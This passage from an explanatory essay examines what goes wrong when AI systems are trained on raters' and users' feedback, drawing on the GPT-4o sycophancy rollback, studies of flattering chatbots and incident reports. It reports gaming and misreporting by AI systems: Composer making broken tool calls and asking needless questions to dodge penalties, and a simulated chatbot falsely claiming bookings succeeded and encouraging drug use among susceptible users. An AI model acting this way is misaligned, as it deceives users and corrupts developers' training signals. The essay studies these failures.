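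A comparison label also omits the rater's reason, so a reward model can infer the wrong one. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A reward model trained only on the choices might learn to penalize the subject even when it is relevant.

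The answers shown to raters limit what they can express. The PRISM answers came from 21 models and varied in tone and in whether they discussed a subject at all. The Community Alignment answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they varied more in content. Yeh and colleagues found that in some HH-RLHF pairs both answers gave harmful advice or false information, so raters had to choose more or less arbitrarily.

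### The rater isn't the person asking

A paid rater doesn't have to live with the answer. She also knows only what the request contains, so even a conscientious rater can make the wrong choice. Suppose the pharmacy hires a careful rater with no medical training and shows her the customer's question about ibuprofen with two answers. Answer A, which the customer received, is friendly and clear and gives a dose. Answer B asks what other medicines she takes and won't recommend anything until she replies. The rater's instructions tell her to reward helpfulness. She chooses A because it deals with the question, its advice is sound for most adults, and nothing on the screen mentions warfarin. Her label trains the reward model to score A above B, even though B's question would have protected the customer. The HH-RLHF data show a mild tendency of this kind, with answers that gave direct advice instead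 of asking a clarifying question 7 points more likely to win.

The company could restore some of the missing knowledge by giving the rater more background, or by asking people to judge answers to their own questions, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM. But someone who wrote the question may also be easier to flatter, and Lambert reports that, for this reason, it is still unsettled whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the reply.

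### Judging before the consequences are known

Even a rater with a stake in the answer usually judges it too soon. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of delaying that judgement. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution might be told that two of the three have it when none does, and rate the conversation highly.

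Liang and colleagues explain the problem by comparing two ways of estimating U, the benefit the customer will eventually get:

V_now = the expected value of U, given what the customer believes after the conversation

V_later = the expected value of U, given the outcome that a separate simulator predicts

The chatbot can raise V_now by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't raise V_later that way because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. The conversation still influences what the customer buys, but it doesn't change whether the television has 8K.

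The researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a large language model in the role of the customer to judge conversations. For the RLHF version, the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the RLHS version (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the judge first learned whether the purchase had met the customer's requirement. The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people recruited online, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after the buyers had learned what they had bought. Buyers could then return the product.

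| | RLHF version | RLHS version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The experiment was also an easy test of the method, because the participants were shopping for imaginary products, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and whether a television has 8K is a yes-or-no question. Simulating the results of career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences happen in several stages.

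### Whose choices the average reflects

Even raters who knew all the consequences would want different things. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study these differences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, they rated up to four opening replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they liked best. The researchers encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects, so the participants probably disagreed more than people do in everyday use.

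The ranking of the models depended on who was judging. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on 100 people were unstable. The models date from 2023. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The preferences of people who don't speak English might well differ more.

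Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's decision. They let small panels choose the model they rated highest on average, and calculated how the rest of the population had rated that model. Panels of 100 tended to choose better than panels of 10, and panels made up only of men tended to choose models that other people liked less. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white people chose models that scored higher across the whole population than those chosen by a representative panel, but left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the population average would have preferred the white panel.

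No choice of panel could have produced a model that suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening replies, even though they compared it with at most three others.

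## What happens when a system is trained on its users' approval?

A company that misreads its users' ratings does no damage until it acts on them. The most direct way to act on them is to use them as one of the reward signals in reinforcement learning. The ratings seem to measure user satisfaction, which is what the company wants. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in the spring of 2025 and withdrew the resulting version within days.

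### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. The process resembles InstructGPT's, but reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

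The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes GPT-4o as a product of head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

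The new version did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four employees said that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidate versions and were more likely to come back to it daily.

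OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the users in the test had liked it.

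OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its own rules prohibited it. Fortune pointed out that the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already said the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just called too sycophantic.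 OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

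OpenAI used users' approval twice in making the update, first as a reward signal in training and then to help choose among the finished candidates. The A/B test therefore couldn't serve as an independent check on the thumbs signal, because both favored models that users liked, while the staff who talked to the model judged it by a different standard.

It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company had changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of any of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The New York Times's sources were more certain and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries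 that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

### How a new signal weakens an old one

OpenAI said the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen without anyone deciding that accuracy matters less. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI published no weights.

Suppose a model can give two answers to a question. Answer P is charming but partly wrong, and answer Q is drier but more accurate. The developer scores both out of ten on accuracy, with a weight of 0.6, and on pleasantness, with a weight of 0.4. The developer then adds users' approval, with a weight of 0.2. If users approve of an answer exactly as much as they find it pleasant, P scores 9 on both pleasantness and approval, and Q scores 5 on both. The weights now add up to 1.2, so the developer divides them all by 1.2. The weight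 on accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and pleasantness and approval together make up the other half.

| | Pleasantness | Accuracy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 9 | 4 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 |
| Answer Q | 5 | 7 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0 |

The change puts P ahead of Q, so training now pushes the model towards charming, less accurate answers on all the questions where the two were close. A much smaller weight would have had the same effect. P scores four points higher than Q on the approval signal and was only 0.2 behind without it, so any weight above 0.05 puts P ahead.

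The example assumes that users don't notice P's mistakes. With the weight at 0.2, P overtakes Q only if users score it more than one point higher. If they caught some of the errors and gave P a 6 and Q a 5.5, Q would stay ahead. An approval signal therefore does the most damage where users are worst at judging accuracy.

### What flattery does to people who like it

Personal advice is one such area, because users can't look up whether they were right to stop speaking to a sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied it in two stages.

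The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what people have done. One source was a set of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them on average. Reddit's voters are not a moral authority, but the researchers report similar results when they used paid crowdworkers as the comparison.

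Three further experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply.

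People who received the flattering replies rated them 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot more. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and in two of the experiments they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A company that collected thumbs ratings, comparisons or return visits from these participants would have concluded that the flattering chatbot was better.

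Cheng and colleagues found that making the reply warm and human or neutral and machine-like did not measurably change its effect on people's judgement, so a company can't solve the problem by removing the gushing language. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect, though this was an exploratory finding.

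Each participant in the experiments received either endorsement or disapproval. There was no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore be that disapproval made people more contrite. In the live conversations, some participants may also have been in the right. The experiments measured only what people intended to do after one conversation. Cheng and colleagues show that approval and good judgement can conflict, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) includes a counterpoint from the Financial Times' data editor, who argues that AI systems tend to steer people towards mainstream and expert opinion, while social media pushes them towards fringe views.

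Delaying the rating would help less with personal advice than it did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where buyers eventually found out that their television lacked 8K. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, she may never hear the friend's side of the story, and she may be just as pleased with the advice a month later.

### Training a coding agent on live use

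Live feedback ought to work best with programmers, because they can check what they are given much better than people who ask for advice about a quarrel. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding agent, Composer, on its users' reactions.

Most coding models learn in simulated environments, where a program sets a task and checks the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes) from real sessions, turns users' responses into reward signals and uses them to adjust the model. If the new version shows no serious decline on a set of standard tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about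 five hours. Because the cycle is short, the model in training is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. With older data, Cursor would risk reinforcing a habit beyond the point where it still helped.

In an A/B test by Cursor, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits in their code and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are also close to the signals that Cursor appears to train on, so the results are stronger evidence that training raised those signals than that the code improved. Still, edits that programmers keep are better evidence of code quality than a thumbs-up given for a kind reply.

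Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. The agent works by calling tools, for instance to open a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful edit scores +1, a failed one scores −1, and the agent has a one in five chance of succeeding at a task. Attempting the task scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call avoids the penalty because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

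The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. With the same invented numbers, asking a question scores better than making an edit whenever the edit's chance of success is below one half, even if the request is clear. Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was editing less and less and changed the reward to stop the decline.

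The pharmacy's assistant needed to ask its customer a question, but the raters for the HH-RLHF dataset tended to mark such questions down. Cursor's reward had the opposite fault. It counted only edits, so it couldn't distinguish a sensible question, such as "Which file do you mean?", from the same question asked to avoid work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for code. But by their account, monitoring the editing rate, rather than user complaints, exposed the needless questions. They also acknowledge that their argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". Cheng's participants got what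 they wanted from the flattering chatbot and had no reason to report it.

### When only a few users can be misled

Average approval can also rise while a system treats a small group of people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, some months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on ratings from other language models playing the users. Each rating marked a single answer as good or bad, as a thumbs rating does, rather than comparing answers.

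In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

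The researchers accept that real people in therapy often value hard truths, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave everyone else suitable advice. It could recognise the 2% because the background information described them as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, but the researchers report the same result without such a direct clue.

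If a service has 10,000 users and 200 of them are susceptible in this way, a rise in approval among those 200 from 20% to 90% raises overall approval by 1.4 percentage points. The company would see this as a modest success.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The tests had often failed to detect the problem in the first place.
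- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less able to catch.

An AI judge given the therapy conversations could usually identify the harmful ones, so someone who knew which conversations to read could have found much of this behaviour. General tests missed it because they didn't include the kinds of users the model had learned to treat differently.

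Paid raters are somewhat better protected than users from a model's tricks. A model usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with memory can use that information in later conversations. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

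All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what would please them. Williams and colleagues argue that a test on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. Their results show what training can do if a few users reward harmful answers, but not how many such users a company has. The mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries cited studies suggesting that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. These people won't necessarily give a harmful answer a thumbs-up, but the group is not negligible at ChatGPT's scale.

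### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI's main remedy was to add another reward signal. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the answers of GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI, rather than its users, decided what counted as sycophancy. If the same kind of scorer both trained and tested the model, some of the improvement may reflect how well the model learned that scorer's idea of sycophancy.

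Outside researchers have since found improvements too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites a study by researchers in New York and London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits alleging that the model caused harm. The courts have not yet decided what part it played.

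OpenAI kept using user signals. GPT-5 is a group of models, and a component called a router decides which one answers each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on real use, including which responses people prefer and when they switch models. In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman later asked for "better use of user signals" in a memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal's reporting.

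These targets make it less clear what the promise to weight long-term satisfaction means. Whether users return each day is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but it had also favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 participants used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that it harmed them, but a company can't assume that someone who keeps coming back is doing well.

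Developers still have good reason to listen to users. OpenAI says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and users' complaints helped expose the GPT-4o problem within two days, after the offline tests and the A/B test had missed it. OpenAI's staff could read those complaints and decide whether they were right. Once ratings become a reward signal, nobody checks each one, and training reinforces whatever earned approval unless the developer sets a minimum standard that approval can't override.

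OpenAI's router combines users' preferences with measured correctness, so it doesn't automatically send questions to a model that people like but that answers them wrongly. How often it still does so depends on how much weight each signal gets, which OpenAI hasn't published either.

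## What can error logs and incident reports teach?

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy with an answer, but developers also keep records of events that don't depend on whether the user enjoyed the conversation. Software automatically writes an error log when it meets a condition that a programmer has marked as a fault, such as a failed database query. An override records that someone with authority over the system, such as an employee, rejected or reversed its decision. A corrected case adds what the system should have done. People write an incident report after investigating a single serious failure.

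The pharmacy's bad advice about ibuprofen could have produced any of them:

| Record | What an entry contains | The pharmacy's version |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic error log | Time, component, error code | 14:02, prescription lookup, no response |
| Override | Time, person, the system's proposal, perhaps a reason | A pharmacist blocks the answer at 14:10: "on warfarin" |
| Corrected case | The situation and the right action | If the lookup fails, ask what else the customer takes before recommending a painkiller |
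| Incident report | Timeline, people affected, causes, repairs | The records supplier changed its login at 14:00, lookups failed for three hours, and the assistant answered without them |

### What a log leaves out

An error log contains only what somebody has already defined as an error. If the pharmacy's lookup had returned an empty list instead of failing, the software would have recorded a success, and the assistant would have had reason to think the customer took nothing else. The log also wouldn't contain errors that users fail to notice.

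Many logs also omit the number of times the system was used. If failed lookups rise from 20 last week to 40 this week while the number of customers doubles, the failure rate is the same, even though the counts alone look like a decline in quality. Entries rarely give the cause of a failure. An engineer would see the same "No response" entry if the supplier's server had crashed, a password had expired or somebody had unplugged a cable.

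### Overrides in a data centre

People who override a system usually know more about the case than a log records. *NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes a system that recommends whether to take faulty equipment out of service in the networks of very large data centres. A separate program first blocks any recommendation that breaks the operator's safety rules. An engineer can then approve the recommendation, ignore it or press a "red button" to override it, and each override is stored with the time, the engineer's identity and an explanation.

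The system gives each situation a score R between 0 and 1 and updates it after feedback:

R_new = R + η(y − R)

Here y is 1 for an approval and 0 for an override, and η sets how fast the score changes. If R is 0.80 and η is 0.1, one override lowers the score to 0.72. If the system recommends only actions that score above 0.75, it will stop recommending this one. Auditors can read the engineer's explanation, but the calculation does not use it.

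In 12 months of real use, engineers pressed the red button to override the system 16 times, on less than 1% of its recommendations. The exact rate is unclear because it depends on how many recommendations the system made. With 2,000 in total, the rate would be 0.8%. But Gaikwad and Doke also say that data centres of this kind make thousands of automated repair decisions a week, and at 2,000 a week the rate would be about 0.015%. Either rate could mean that the engineers agreed with the system, that they had stopped checking it, or that the safety rules had already removed the worst suggestions. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking the recommendations the engineers accepted.

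Gaikwad and Doke also report that repair times for performance faults fell by a third on average, without explaining how they made the comparison. Their evidence that the system improves by learning from overrides comes from a simulation in which a formula replaced the engineers and issued an override whenever the system's score was far from a hidden correct one. The simulated system did best when it learned from overrides, adjusted its threshold and chose when to retrain. But the formula always had a correct answer to compare with, and real engineers may disagree with one another or change their minds. Sixteen real overrides are too few to show whether learning from them improved the system in the data centres.

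### A verdict or a correction

An override shows that the system was wrong, but not necessarily what would have been right. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much that difference matters. They gave tool-using AI agents 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank, with another model playing the customer. To succeed, an agent had to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 policy documents and leave the bank's database in exactly the right state.

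Each agent attempted every task four times under one of three arrangements:

- **No feedback.** The agent could search the bank's documents but remembered nothing from earlier attempts.
- **A verdict.** After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note for next time. If it had failed, the note could only be a warning about what to avoid.
- **A correction.** After a failed attempt, the agent also received the verified sequence of actions and a comparison with what it had done. It then had to write a rule of the form "when a customer wants this, do that".

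Nobody retrained the models. The notes went into a searchable store outside them.

| | No feedback | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: successful attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: successful attempts | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved at least once | 40 | not tested | 62 |

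On the first attempt, when the store was empty, the three arrangements performed about equally well. By the fourth, Mistral Large solved 14 tasks with verdicts and 23 with corrections. Corrections helped more because a warning rules out only one mistake, such as opening the wrong account for a customer. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without feedback, it solved five with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

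The one advantage of verdicts was that after Mistral Large solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. The margin of error is wide, and the verdicts may have mostly preserved successes on tasks the model could already solve.

Even a verified correction may not include the reason for it. Tablan and colleagues told the agents not to invent reasons, and to write that the reason was undocumented when nothing in the conversation supported one. An agent that knows a rule but not the reason for it can apply the rule to a customer who only resembles the original one, and the researchers think this sometimes happened.

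The experiment was a favourable test because every verdict and correction was right. The agents also met the same tasks again, so the results apply to recurring problems, not new ones. Each arrangement ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory store. In a real bank, somebody would have to work out the right action for each failed case, and their time would be the main expense.

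The notes still helped after a change of model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17.0% with notes it had built up itself. A company that records corrections in plain words may therefore keep some of their value when it replaces the model.

### Searching conversations for failures that nobody defined

Overrides and corrections depend on somebody noticing a failure. To find the failures nobody noticed, a developer has to look through conversations, but there are millions of them and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to read the conversations.

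Clio uses a model to answer a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software groups answers with similar meanings, and a second model gives each group a title and a short summary. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

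Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's definition of an error. They asked Claude to rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's existing classifiers, which are programs that flag conversations as harmful. The classifiers had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how hard their characters could hit. They had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material, which Anthropic prohibits. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparisons would not have revealed harms that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

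Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, so a log of individual violations would not have shown the network.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also removes rare failures. If the pharmacy's assistant gave dangerous advice to three people, Clio would normally leave out their conversations because the group was too small. Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum when it investigates abuse, and a few authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is still not useful for finding a single extreme case.

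Anthropic has also tested opening Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that friction between users and Claude was common but often useful, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A developer who counted every rephrased request as a failure would have misread many of those conversations.

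The outside teams saw only the groups, so they couldn't check whether a badly worded question had produced nonsense. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions from the results because it suspected this kind of error. Clio's 94% accuracy applies to topics, not to judgements of how Claude behaved. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, even though it knows how many conversations it sampled, a number most error logs lack.

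Researchers also dispute how well Clio protects users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on invented medical chats and showed that an attacker who planted conversations in the data could recover private details about another user. Anthropic's outside auditors at Imperial College London had failed to identify anyone from the published results, but the company had left planted conversations off its list of threats because it considered them impractical. Annamalai and colleagues think that wider access for researchers makes such attacks more likely. *Urania* (2025) describes an alternative that uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. This guarantee also makes it harder to report events that affected only a few people.

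### An incident report from Anthropic

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before it answered. Users had complained that the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. The company reversed the change on 7 April.
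- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later turn, and Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

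The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

Overall ratings would have been a poor guide to the March bug. Suppose the bug affected 5% of sessions and doubled the share of answers with a thumbs-down in those sessions, from 2% to 4%. The overall share would rise only from 2% to 2.1%, which ordinary weekly variation could easily hide. An engineer who separated out the sessions that had been idle for an hour would see the doubling at once, but would not have known from the ratings to do so.

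The investigation also showed that Anthropic had to change a setting, a piece of code and a sentence of instructions to fix the problem. If it had instead used the bad ratings as a reward signal, it would have trained the model to make up for faults in the product around it.

The reduced reasoning was a different kind of problem, because the software worked as intended. Anthropic had accepted slightly worse answers in return for shorter waits, and its users disagreed with that tradeoff. Most left the setting at medium even after the company made it easier to see and change, which could be mistaken for satisfaction. Anthropic reversed its decision because users complained.

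Anthropic credits users who sent specific reports or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. The bug still took more than a week to find. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it.

The company was investigating itself, and it didn't publish how many users or sessions each change had affected. Its earlier experience also hadn't prevented a similar delay. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described three infrastructure bugs from the previous summer, and the company had found the first complaints about those bugs hard to tell from normal variation too.

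When developers are slow to find the cause of a fault, it can also reach their next product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that had favoured mentions of the creatures and filtered them out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the new model.

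### Reports from outsiders and to regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish these accounts, but outsiders also find failures, and they may not know whom to tell or whether a company will punish them for looking. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where researchers have long reported weaknesses to the companies responsible. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so that developers can reproduce them and decide which are urgent, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also recommends a way to pass reports on to other affected companies, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's. An outsider's report can prove that a failure is possible, but the company's logs are still needed to learn how many users have encountered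 it.

European law will require some companies to look for failures and report them. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. These providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it, and must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

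Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has informed the authorities.

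The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to track and report serious incidents.

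The deadlines in Article 73 depend on the provider knowing about the incident. If the pharmacy's assistant counted as high-risk and the customer with the sore knee went to hospital with internal bleeding, the 15 days would not begin until the provider heard about it, and the only feedback she had given was a thumbs-up.

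## What is lost when feedback becomes a single score?

Anthropic's engineers could repair Claude Code because some users described what had gone wrong. Reinforcement learning can't use such descriptions directly, because it maximizes a numerical reward. Once a reward model has turned people's judgements into scores, very different situations can produce the same score, or the same gap between two scores.

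| What disappears | Two situations that can look identical afterwards |
|---|---|
| The reason | A rater rejects an answer because the dose is wrong, or because the tone is cold |
| Separate qualities | An answer is accurate but rude, or polite but partly wrong |
| Disagreement | Everyone slightly prefers answer A, or most people insist on A and the rest insist on B |
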